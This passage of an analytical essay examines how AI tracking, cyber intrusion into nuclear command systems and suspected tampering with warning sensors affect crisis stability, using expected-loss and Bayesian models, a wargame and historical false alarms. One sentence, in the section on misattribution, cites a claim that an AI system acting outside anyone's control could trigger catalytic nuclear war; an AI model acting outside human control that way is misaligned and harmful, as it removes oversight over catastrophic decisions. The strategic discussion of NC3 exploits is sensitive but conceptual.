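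Tracking a rival's forces lowers L1 for the state doing the tracking and raises r for the rival. The tracking state may also feel rushed, because a launcher it can see now may be hidden in an hour. A cyber exploit that could stop a rival's forces from receiving orders would create a similar advantage.

Finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it, however. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the attacker has to keep track of the target until the weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres during a 30-minute missile flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If a nearby armed drone could strike within two minutes, the area would be less than 6 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs good software and weapons that are either close to the target or able to change course in flight.

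It also needs to find almost every launcher. Suppose a rival has 20 launchers and the tracking system has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all 20 is only about 36 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 99.5 percent chance of locating each one. Every launcher the system misses might still destroy a city, so L1 could stay high until the tracking was nearly perfect. In practice the errors would not be independent, since bad weather or one successful trick could hide many launchers at once.

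The state under surveillance can make its forces harder to find. It can move launchers more often, hide them in tunnels or under cover, build decoys, and jam or shoot down the drones. Submarines can avoid the watched passages or stay in waters that their own navy protects. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an adversary can also deceive image-recognition systems by feeding them false data that they misidentify with high confidence, or by corrupting their training data. But a launcher that moves often is more likely to break down or be detected, and forces that keep radio silence are harder to command.

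These limits make a reliable disarming strike against a large and varied arsenal unlikely for now. They offer less protection to a state with a few launchers and no submarines. A leader might also overestimate the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early "hype periods" when people think a technology works better than it does. In the illustrative model with r at 0.9 and p at 0.7, a leader who believed that tracking had reduced L1 to 60 would strike. If L1 were really 90, striking would bring a loss of 90, compared with an expected loss of 69.3 from verifying.

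The essay also warns that states whose forces become easier to track may feel pressure to strike first. The model only partly supports this. If the tracking state's own forces are secure, L1 remains high for its rival, which would gain little by attacking them. Even with r at 0.9, the rival would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. The rival might be more likely to disperse its launchers or plan to launch on warning. It could also fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into stopping, as Acton suggests. The pressure for a full first strike is greater when both sides' forces are vulnerable.

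Schelling's argument implies that both sides would be safer if neither could find the other's forces. But governments have seldom wanted to rely on a rival's restraint. *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) concludes that American leaders were never comfortable with mutual vulnerability, except for brief periods while McNamara was defense secretary. Given that history, a state that could track a rival's missiles would probably do so.

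### The option to back down

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) that an advantage in striking first is not enough to make a crisis unstable. He accepted that a state might strike first even if it expected terrible retaliation, because it thought war was coming anyway and wanted to suffer less. But he also described games that remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability. He concluded that the usual reasoning gives too much weight to the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

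The option to back down, which the strike-or-verify model leaves out, helps explain how this can happen. A leader who fears an attack can usually offer to concede whatever the crisis is about. Suppose that conceding would end the danger at a loss of 30. In the second row of the table, striking leads to a loss of 60 and verifying to a loss of 67.2, so conceding is the best choice.

The option to concede can also calm a crisis even if neither side uses it. If each side knows that the other would rather concede than fire, each has less reason to expect an attack. Suppose this lowers p from 0.7 to 0.2. The expected loss from verifying is then 19.2, which is lower than the loss from striking or conceding, so both sides can wait.

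This reasoning fails if conceding does not stop the attack. Conceding, with a loss of 30, would be worse than striking, with a loss of 60, if there were more than a 30 percent chance of also suffering the full loss of 100 anyway. A leader who expects to be killed or overthrown after conceding may also see little benefit in it. Conceding takes time too, because the leader has to decide, send a message, and persuade the rival to believe it and call off its forces. A very fast attack could therefore make a crisis more dangerous by removing the option to back down, as well as by leaving less time to verify.

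O'Neill describes Powell's game as one of complete information, in which each side knows what the other wants and can do. Real governments conceal much of this, and a state that has learned to track its rival's submarines has good reason to keep that ability secret. According to O'Neill's survey, models in which governments have full information and foresight tend to treat escalation as a tool that each side controls, while models that limit governments' knowledge or judgment usually predict a spiral of moves and responses that governments don't control.

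Uncertainty can also be part of a strategy. *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner, 1991) models states with incomplete information and an incentive to strike first. In these models, counterforce weapons serve to convince a rival that the state might attack as a last resort, not to make a first strike safe. This could strengthen the state's position in a crisis, but it works by raising the rival's estimate of p, which also makes it harder for the rival to decide to wait.

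A first-strike advantage could even discourage states from starting a crisis. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models two states that first decide whether to begin a conventional war and then whether to use nuclear weapons. If one state could destroy most of the other's arsenal, it would be tempted to do so once fighting began. The weaker state would expect this and want to fire before losing its weapons, which would give the stronger state a further reason to attack. Both can foresee this, so neither starts the war.

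This is the reverse side of the stability-instability paradox, the idea that secure nuclear forces make smaller wars more likely because both countries feel safe enough to fight them. Kroenig and Trager tested the idea with data on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, which included 46 militarised disputes. They found that moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a dispute.

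The finding offers limited reassurance about AI. Under the study's basic measure, a balance was unstable if one state had no reliable way to deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. That is very different from a balance in which both states have large arsenals and one has learned to track the other's launchers. The disputes studied also included threats and shows of force as well as wars. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that in some models with incomplete information, a nuclear advantage makes the stronger side more aggressive and increases both conventional and nuclear conflict.

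Their argument also requires both states to know about the advantage before fighting starts. If drones and sensors located most of a rival's launchers several days into a conventional war, the discovery would come too late to deter either side from starting the war. Both would already have reached the stage when the temptation to fire first is strongest.

### Why leaders have rarely pre-empted

History gives some support to the view that the danger is exaggerated. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been very rare, as Avey (2023) notes. Horowitz and colleagues write that the threat of mutual destruction led both the United States and the Soviet Union to give pre-emption a lower priority in their nuclear war plans. They also cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never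 Happen".

The illustrative model suggests one reason. Its value of 0.7 for p is extremely high, and most leaders in a crisis probably think an immediate attack is much less likely. If p were 0.05, striking would reduce expected losses only if L1 were below 5, even if the government were certain to lose its forces by waiting. A first strike would therefore have to prevent more than 95 percent of the damage, which few leaders with a nuclear-armed rival could have expected. At such a low value of p, a moderate improvement in tracking or the loss of a few minutes would not change the decision.

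Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is a familiar exception in conventional war. Israeli leaders thought war was likely (p was high), and their aircraft could destroy much of the Egyptian air force on the ground (L1 was far below L2). Neither side could have destroyed the other's cities in reply, so the attacker risked much less than a nuclear-armed state would.

The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI made nuclear forces easy to find. Leaders may have held back because both sides' forces were hard to destroy, which better tracking could change. They may also have held back for reasons that would remain, such as a reluctance to kill millions of people on uncertain evidence. The record cannot show which reason mattered more.

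Leaders in different countries may also place different values on acting first. Zatsepina cites research finding that Russian thinking about deterrence has historically emphasised pre-emption. This does not mean that a Russian leader would fire on weak evidence, and the lower priority that Soviet war plans gave to pre-emption is evidence against it. But an American leader who believed that Russia favoured pre-emption would assign a higher value to p in a crisis, even if Russian leaders did not intend to attack.

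## How hidden cyber access weakens confidence in retaliation

A government can usually see some dangers to its nuclear forces, such as bombers parked too close together or drones following its launchers, but it may not be able to tell that a rival has broken into the network that carries its launch orders. Its missiles would look as ready as before, and its leader would keep relying on a threat to retaliate that the government might no longer be able to carry out.

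### The cyber commitment problem

A nuclear missile loses little of its power when a rival learns about it, because no defence can reliably stop every warhead. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases, and this openness helped it deter an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber exploits do lose their power when revealed, because the target can then repair the flaw or rearrange the network. Stuxnet, a program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched their systems against it within weeks of its discovery.

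Suppose a state finds a way to block a rival's launch orders. To win a dispute without fighting, it would have to convince the rival that the rival's own missiles would not fire. But a vague threat would sound like a bluff, and proof would show the rival what to repair. The rival could promise not to repair the flaw, but the first state would not believe it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Japan faced an older version of it in 1941, when it could not use its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

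A state that has hacked its rival's missile systems keeps its access secret. It now expects to suffer less in a war, so it has less reason to compromise. The rival still believes its missiles deter the other side, so it sees no reason to compromise either.

An invented example shows why the secrecy matters. Two states are in a crisis in which either would lose 30 by backing down and 100 in a nuclear war. State B has made it clear that it will stand firm. State A would normally back down, since losing 30 is better than losing 100. But A has secretly gained access that would block most of B's retaliation and reduce A's loss in a war to 20, so it now prefers to fight. B doesn't know about the access and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that A will fight. To B, the expected loss from standing firm therefore appears to be 10, less than the 30 it would lose by backing down. B stands firm,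 A fights, and B loses 100.

Both states would be better off if B knew the truth, because B would then back down. But A cannot tell B without risking the access that gives it the advantage.

Suspecting that A had secret access could have some of the same effect on B as knowing it. If B thought the chance of such access was more than about 22 percent, backing down would have the lower expected loss. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that fear of a weakened deterrent may make states more careful, but they still expect a state to underestimate its vulnerability when a rival has penetrated its systems.

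### What happens if the target finds out

A state that discovers an intrusion loses its false confidence in its ability to retaliate, but this doesn't always make the crisis safer. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possible results by whether an intrusion is real, whether the target detects one and whether it can remove it. A target may also think it has detected an intrusion that never happened, either by mistake or because its rival wants to frighten it.

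| What the target does | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence works normally | War is more likely, because the target is too confident |
| Detects an intrusion but cannot remove it | A bluff may win concessions, or the target may fire early | The intruder may win concessions, or the target may fire early |
| Detects an intrusion and removes it | Mistrust grows | The military balance recovers, but mistrust grows |

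Most writing on the subject concerns the case where the target discovers the intrusion and may fire because it fears losing its weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the discovery could instead persuade the target that it is too weak to fight. But an agreement reached this way may not last, because the target can abandon it after repairing its system.

They expect the problem to be worst between unequal powers, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state is better able to break in, and has good reason to, because it could hope to stop most of a small arsenal. The weaker state, unaware of the access, may risk war because it believes its few weapons protect it. Access that would help the stronger state in a war therefore also makes the war more likely. Two states with good network defences, such as the United States and Russia, are in less danger.

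In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) lists 21 ways cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation and considers the commitment problem the most dangerous. Most of the others require confusion, panic or a malfunction, so calm leaders might avoid them, but the commitment problem could lead two clear-headed governments into war because one of them lacks a crucial fact.

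Lindsay also considers all 21 very unlikely. An intruder would need long preparation, detailed knowledge of both the technology and the people who operate it, and continuing intelligence about whether the target had noticed. Few intelligence agencies could manage this against a working nuclear command system.

Even a successful intruder might gain only a delay. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) thinks a "kill switch" that permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command is fanciful, and that an attacker could at most hope for something like a pause button. Nuclear-armed states probably have several partly separate systems, and given enough time they could find ways to send orders without electronics.

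Temporarily disrupting an enemy's command is useful mainly to a state that is ready to attack during the disruption. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing reportedly aimed to disrupt Soviet command with electronic warfare and deception. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that planners would have used it without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would eventually have recovered. A state whose cyber exploit would disrupt command only temporarily therefore has a reason to prepare other counterforce attacks and to carry them out quickly.

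An exploit in a rival's command system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. A leader who wrongly believes that the rival's missiles will not fire may take the same risks as one who is right. That mistake would be easy to make, because nobody can fully test an exploit against a real command system.

### Entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems

An intruder trying to win a conventional war may also damage a nuclear command system, because nuclear and conventional forces can share equipment and command links. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of this overlap, called entanglement. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American early-warning satellites and radars detect nuclear attacks but also help defend against conventional missiles. Some Chinese bases are responsible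 for both nuclear and conventional missile brigades, so the brigades may share command links.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a non-nuclear attack on a shared command system that aims only to weaken the rival's conventional operations. Acton thinks the danger is growing because conventional and cyber weapons increasingly threaten command systems, and American, Chinese and Russian military plans all include attacks on them. The United States also relies more on shared systems than it used to, and cost-cutting since the Cold War has left it with fewer backups.

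An attack on early-warning satellites could make American leaders wrongly fear a nuclear attack. Acton and colleagues point out that even leaders who expect no immediate nuclear attack might worry about losing the sensors they would need to find mobile launchers later, which could tempt them to strike while they still could. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, added to the danger by threatening a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

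A cyberattack also risks spreading by accident. Planners can see what stands next to a building before they bomb it, but mapping every connection between a conventional military network and a nuclear one is much harder. Testing an exploit can reveal it, and the intruder may then lose it. An attack on an air-defence network could therefore reach a nuclear system the attacker meant to avoid.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* argues that the danger is exaggerated. It notes that states have attacked systems capable of both nuclear and conventional missions without causing a nuclear war. Entanglement may even deter attacks, because leaders may decide such targets are too risky to hit. This is good evidence about aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, but weaker evidence about warning satellites and command links, whose loss could affect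 a country's whole arsenal.

### Spying or preparing to attack

States have defensive reasons to spy on a rival's NC3, since this may be the most reliable way to tell whether the rival is preparing to launch. But an intruder who can copy data may also be able to do damage, and Lindsay notes that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance.

A target that finds an intruder's software during a crisis may not have time to work out whether it only collects information or can also cause damage. Even if analysts establish that it only collects information, the intruder could install something more harmful through the same security flaw until the target finds and repairs it.

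Acton points out another difference from ordinary spying. If a satellite is looking for hidden launchers, their owner usually doesn't know whether the camouflage has worked. But a government that finds an intruder in its command network knows that at least one defence has failed. Finding no intruder offers little reassurance, because a skilled one might leave no sign. In a crisis, operators might therefore blame an ordinary equipment fault on a rival.

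*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how this could affect a crisis between the United States and China. It compares the views of both countries' leaders and how their militaries organise cyber operations, and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". This modest conclusion is fair, given how little either government has revealed.

The target may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers in the United States, Canada and Israel.

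States can cause such mistakes deliberately. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in which Russian hackers reportedly planted clues pointing to North Korea. Strategists call a war between two nuclear powers a catalytic war if a third party sets it off. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) suggests that the third party could be an AI system acting outside anyone's control, and describes this as a plausible near-term problem.

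One possible remedy is for states to promise not to intrude into each other's NC3. When Perkovich and colleagues brought together American and Chinese experts, the Chinese generally welcomed such restraint, while the Americans mostly considered it unwise or impractical. Acton thinks each side might keep the promise because the other could detect a violation and respond in kind. But the promise would be least effective against undetected intrusions, which are the kind that cause the commitment problem. Acton also proposes that only a head of state or government should be able to approve such an intrusion, which would at least make someone consider the danger beforehand.

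### A wargame with 580 players

Many writers expect fear of intrusion to make leaders fire first. In a foreword to Perkovich and colleagues' paper, Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writes that a cyberattack on nuclear command would put heavy pressure on a state to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. Schneider and colleagues tested this idea in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it twelve times, at universities and military colleges in several countries and once online.

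Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. Its rival, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the milder scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to use any means to keep it. In the severe scenario, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions, and each player then answered a survey.

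The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit that was very likely to work against Other State's NC3 and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Others learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them. A third set had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

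| Result | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, mild scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, mild scenario | 45% | About half as many | – | – |
| Used the exploit, severe scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, mild scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

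Teams rarely used nuclear weapons. In the severe scenario, 9 percent did, although 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert and 85 percent launched air attacks. One player who played the head of government reported being "overruled and impeached" after arguing for a nuclear strike.

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, about six of these teams had only the exploit and about three also had the vulnerability. The chance of all nine having the exploit by luck would be less than 1 in 500. The difference between the two groups' rates, 21 and 11 percent, is much less certain because it depends on about three teams.

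The exploit seems to have mattered because it made a disarming attack look possible. In the severe scenario, 43 teams planned a counterforce campaign against Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack against NC3, and another 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Only four did not include a cyberattack on NC3. Many players also thought the exploit was less escalatory than bombing because it was covert.

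Schneider and colleagues attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. That is debatable for the teams with the exploit, since the researchers had told them it would probably work. The evidence for overconfidence is better among the teams without an exploit. In the severe scenario, a little over 30 percent of them wrote one into their plans, although their instructions said they had no access to Other State's NC3.

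The vulnerability had nearly the opposite effect. In teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the mild scenario and 48 percent in the severe one said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would fire. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Only one vulnerable team had a majority who said the vulnerability encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had the exploit.

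Some vulnerable teams turned to predelegation or automatic launch to protect their ability to retaliate. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and planned to tell Other State. This might discourage an intruder, but a commander could also mistake a communications failure for an attack.

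### What the game implies about pre-emption

The results count against the claim that fear of being hacked is enough to make leaders fire first. The vulnerable teams behaved more like State B in the earlier example when it suspects the truth and backs down. The teams most willing to attack thought they could stop the other side from retaliating.

The claim could still hold for a leader whose communications fail while missiles might be on the way. The players knew that a rival could attack their command system, but they never experienced such a failure. A leader who did could react differently from one who had only read an intelligence report.

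The game also tested only part of the commitment problem. It showed that having an exploit could make a team bolder, but because the teams had no live opponent, it did not show how a target unaware of the danger behaves or whether the two sides would end up at war. The teams' choices in the first scenario did not affect the second, so no team had to deal with the other side's response.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unusually powerful. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely changed people's behaviour, and the evidence for that finding would have been stronger if even this exploit had made no difference. They consider such an exploit unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups, so the percentages describe something close to a worst case.

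About 71 percent of the players were American, and only 15 percent identified themselves as cyber experts and 16 percent as nuclear experts. Real cabinets would have more information and far more to lose. But the study reports that nuclear and cyber experts were among those who used the exploit, so the results do not come only from inexperienced players.

### Cyber operations in real crises

Cyber operations have historically caused less escalation than many theories predict. A Cato Institute analysis found that they had not been escalatory and had seldom achieved decisive results. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) draws on simulations and surveys and concludes that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis. A leader under pressure to respond can disrupt a rival's computers instead of bombing its bases, and can do it secretly enough that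 the rival's public does not demand revenge.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes the debate over cyber stability. Optimists say that no state has answered a cyberattack with conventional military force. Pessimists reply that states are getting closer to causing deaths and major destruction through cyberattacks outside wartime, so the past may be a poor guide.

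Distinguishing conflict within cyberspace from escalation beyond it makes the two views easier to reconcile. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, find that conflict in cyberspace has steadily intensified but has not yet led to conventional war. They suggest that one reason may be that the major cyber powers have generally avoided fighting one another since the Cold War. If so, the restraint may depend as much on the wider political situation as on the nature of cyber operations, and it could weaken in a more violent period.

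Fischerkeller (2021) notes in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Being hacked does not usually provoke a war, but the evidence for this comes mostly from cases of spying, theft or disruption, where the victim had no reason to fear for its nuclear forces. It does not show what would happen if a government found an intruder in its launch network while a rival's army was crossing its border.

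### AI, software flaws and encryption

AI can search software for flaws automatically. Attackers can use it to look for a way into a network, and defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws first. But defenders still have to repair each flaw they find, so they may fall behind if they learn of many at once.

Healey and Singh suggest that AI might also help defenders by producing more secure software and spotting attacks sooner. But attackers can use AI too, and Healey and Singh doubt that anyone can confidently predict which side will benefit more.

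Faster repairs could have mixed effects on the commitment problem. They would make secret access harder to keep, so fewer states would have it in a crisis. But a state that still had access might expect to lose it soon, and so have a stronger reason to use it.

Encryption keeps messages private and lets recipients check who sent them, so a serious weakness in it could affect command links as well as banks and websites. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption now in use. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published three standards meant to resist such an attack.

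Military networks can take years to replace, so some may keep using older methods after banks and websites have moved on. AI could make that delay more dangerous by helping researchers find new weaknesses in the older methods. It could also expose weaknesses in their replacements.

None of this shows that anyone has gained access to a nuclear command system. A tool that finds flaws in ordinary software may be less useful against these systems, which combine old and new equipment, much of it secret and some cut off from other networks. Perkovich and colleagues warn that this complexity also makes it practically impossible for the systems' owners to understand all their weaknesses. Advances in AI could therefore affect a crisis even without an intrusion, by making one government more suspicious of its own systems and another more confident that it could break in. In the wargame, suspicion tended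 to make players cautious, while confidence in an exploit made them more willing to attack.

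## How suspected tampering changes the meaning of a warning

A leader who suspects an intrusion has reason to doubt the country's warning screens as well as its weapons. Possible tampering makes an alarm weaker evidence of an attack, which could prevent a mistaken launch. But it also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring, so the leader may start to fear an attack that the screens don't show.

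### How much to believe an alarm

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before it sounded. Call that earlier chance q. Let d be the chance that the system sounds if there is an attack, and f the chance that it sounds if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives

P(attack given alarm) = q × d / [q × d + (1 − q) × f].

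The values here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night (q) is 0.001, the chance that the system detects an attack (d) is 0.99, and the chance of a false alarm on a night without an attack (f) is 0.001. In a million nights there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would also give false alarms on 999 of the 999,000 nights without an attack. An alarm would therefore be real only about half the time, even though the system is rarely wrong.

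Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an intruder controls the channel, and that a channel under an intruder's control sounds an alarm on one night in ten, whether or not there is an attack. Over a million nights, false alarms rise from 999 to nearly 6,000, while detected attacks fall slightly, to about 946. The chance that an alarm is real drops to about 14 percent. When no alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is still tiny, but about 5.5 times higher than before.

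In a crisis an attack is more likely to begin with. The last column of the table sets q at 0.05.

| What the leader sees | Chance of attack when q = 0.001 | Chance of attack when q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, trusted channel | 50% | 98% |
| Alarm, 5% chance of an intruder | 14% | 89% |
| Silence, trusted channel | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Silence, 5% chance of an intruder | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 350 |

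In the strike-or-verify model, a leader who would probably lose the country's forces by waiting did better to strike once the chance of attack passed about 60 percent. For a leader with secure forces, the threshold was above 90 percent. A trusted alarm leaves the chance of attack below both thresholds on an ordinary night but raises it above both in the crisis. A suspect alarm in the crisis raises it to 89 percent, which is just too low for the leader with secure forces to strike, but the leader with vulnerable forces still would. That leader would have to put the chance of an intruder at about one in four before the alarm became too weak to justify a strike.

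The assumption about the intruder is crude. A rival planning an attack would want to silence the warning system as the rival's missiles took off. If the leader suspected that, silence would be much less reassuring, and an alarm would be almost as convincing as before. Someone who wanted to start a war between two other countries would instead set off a false alarm. The leader therefore has to guess whether there is an intruder and who it might be.

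Leaders would also have to guess at the other numbers. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American warning system, notes that the evidence for such probabilities may be thin, making the figures imprecise. Nobody has ever observed a large nuclear attack, so q and d rest on judgment and tests. There is more evidence about harmless events. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that in 1979 and 1980 American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year to involve potential threats to North America.

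A crisis may also raise f. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that officers normally have time to dismiss a minor anomaly before anyone senior hears of it. In a crisis, if they cannot explain an anomaly before the deadline for a launch decision, they have to treat it as a possible attack. With less time to decide, more false alarms reach the leader, even if the equipment is no worse. If this raised f from 0.001 to 0.01, a trusted alarm in the crisis example would be right 84 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

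### When one fault reaches both sensors

The usual way to check an uncertain alarm is to use a second sensor. If two trustworthy and independent sensors both sound on the ordinary night, the second alarm raises the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Even if each sensor independently has a 5 percent chance of being under an intruder's control, two alarms still mean a 96 percent chance of attack.

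If a single intrusion would set off both sensors, two alarms mean only a 16 percent chance of attack, barely more than the 14 percent from one. Accidental errors would almost never set off both sensors on the same night, so nearly all false double alarms would come from intrusions, which would set off both every time.

The American rule that satellites and radar must agree protects well against sensor faults. Barrett notes that it does not screen out faults that arise elsewhere, such as one at NORAD, the North American warning command, in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, so that they could check that the line was working. A faulty computer chip began inserting the digit 2 into that number, so the messages reported missiles that did not exist.

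At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD replied more than once that its sensors had detected nothing, but the last alert did not end until 33 minutes after the first display. By then an airborne command post had taken off in the Pacific. The fault returned three days later and the crews started their engines again, although officers already knew the system was producing errors.

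Officers at Strategic Air Command gave great weight to the warning display even though their direct feed from the satellites and radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests that an assessment produced by sophisticated AI would be harder to dismiss than a row of strange numbers. Calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

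The incident was an accident, but Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, two senators who investigated it, worried that an adversary could deliberately insert "stray and erroneous data" and confuse operators until the whole warning system became less effective.

A second sensor is most useful when it detects nothing. In the crisis example, suppose the suspect channel gives a warning but a trusted, independent radar shows nothing. The chance of attack falls from 89 percent to about 8 percent. If there is a separate 5 percent chance of an intruder in the radar, the chance of attack falls only to 31 percent, which is still below both leaders' thresholds. But this check takes time, because a radar cannot see missiles until they have been in flight for ten minutes or more.

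Requiring sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each of two sensors would independently detect 90 percent of attacks, at least one would detect 99 percent, but both would detect only 81 percent. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". The article, co-written by someone who managed research on such sensors, argues that the designers worried too much about false alarms.

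### What finding an intruder does to the estimate

Finding an intruder in the warning network makes its alarms less credible, but it may also make an attack seem more likely. Suppose officers in the crisis example find suspicious software and now think there is a 50 percent chance that an intruder controls the channel. If nothing else changed, an alarm would mean a 36 percent chance of attack instead of 89 percent. But the leader may see the intrusion as preparation for a strike and raise q from 5 percent to 20 percent. An alarm would then mean a 73 percent chance of attack, which is high enough for the leader with vulnerable forces to strike.

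The effect is larger when no warning appears. Before the discovery, the chance of an attack in that case was about 0.3 percent, and afterwards it is 11 percent. Almost any government that saw such a high chance of a hidden attack would disperse its forces or raise their alert level, and its rival would then have to interpret a warning of its own.

An equipment failure could have the same effect if it looked like sabotage. Barrett imagines a future in which Russia has let its warning system decay and only one satellite can see the American missile fields. The satellite detects flares that might be launches, burning gas, or sunlight on clouds. Then space debris destroys it. Russian officers have minutes to decide whether someone destroyed the satellite on purpose, and the question is far more urgent if the two countries are already in a crisis.

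Warning officers may even have given tension the same weight as a sensor reading. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the rival's intentions, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. One faulty sensor during a tense week could therefore have produced such an assessment. Under Bayes' rule, a leader should take tension into account, but only once. If a warning officer has already raised the estimated probability of an attack because of the crisis, a leader who raises it again for the same reason counts the crisis twice.

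### Petrov's judgment

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge an alarm of this kind shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a satellite system. The system had entered service that year to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. That night it reported the launch of one American missile, then four more.

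Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce background light. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Different clouds caught the light in turn, which would explain why the system reported one launch after another.

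Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Bayes' rule shows why these were good reasons. In the formula, d should be the chance that an attack would produce this particular alarm, with five launches, rather than any alarm. If only 1 percent of attacks would begin that way, then with q at 0.05 and f at 0.001, the chance of attack is 34 percent instead of 98 percent. If the untested satellites were also ten times as likely to produce this false alarm, the chance would be 5 percent, the same as before the alarm, because a fault would produce it as often as an attack would. If radar then detected no missiles, the chance would fall below 0.1 percent.

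Petrov's decision was probably less solitary than popular accounts imply. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for information. There were also several levels of command above him, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, says instead that Petrov did not report the alarm and that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if he had. Confirming the alarm would have made the night more dangerous, but that mistake alone would probably not have caused a launch.

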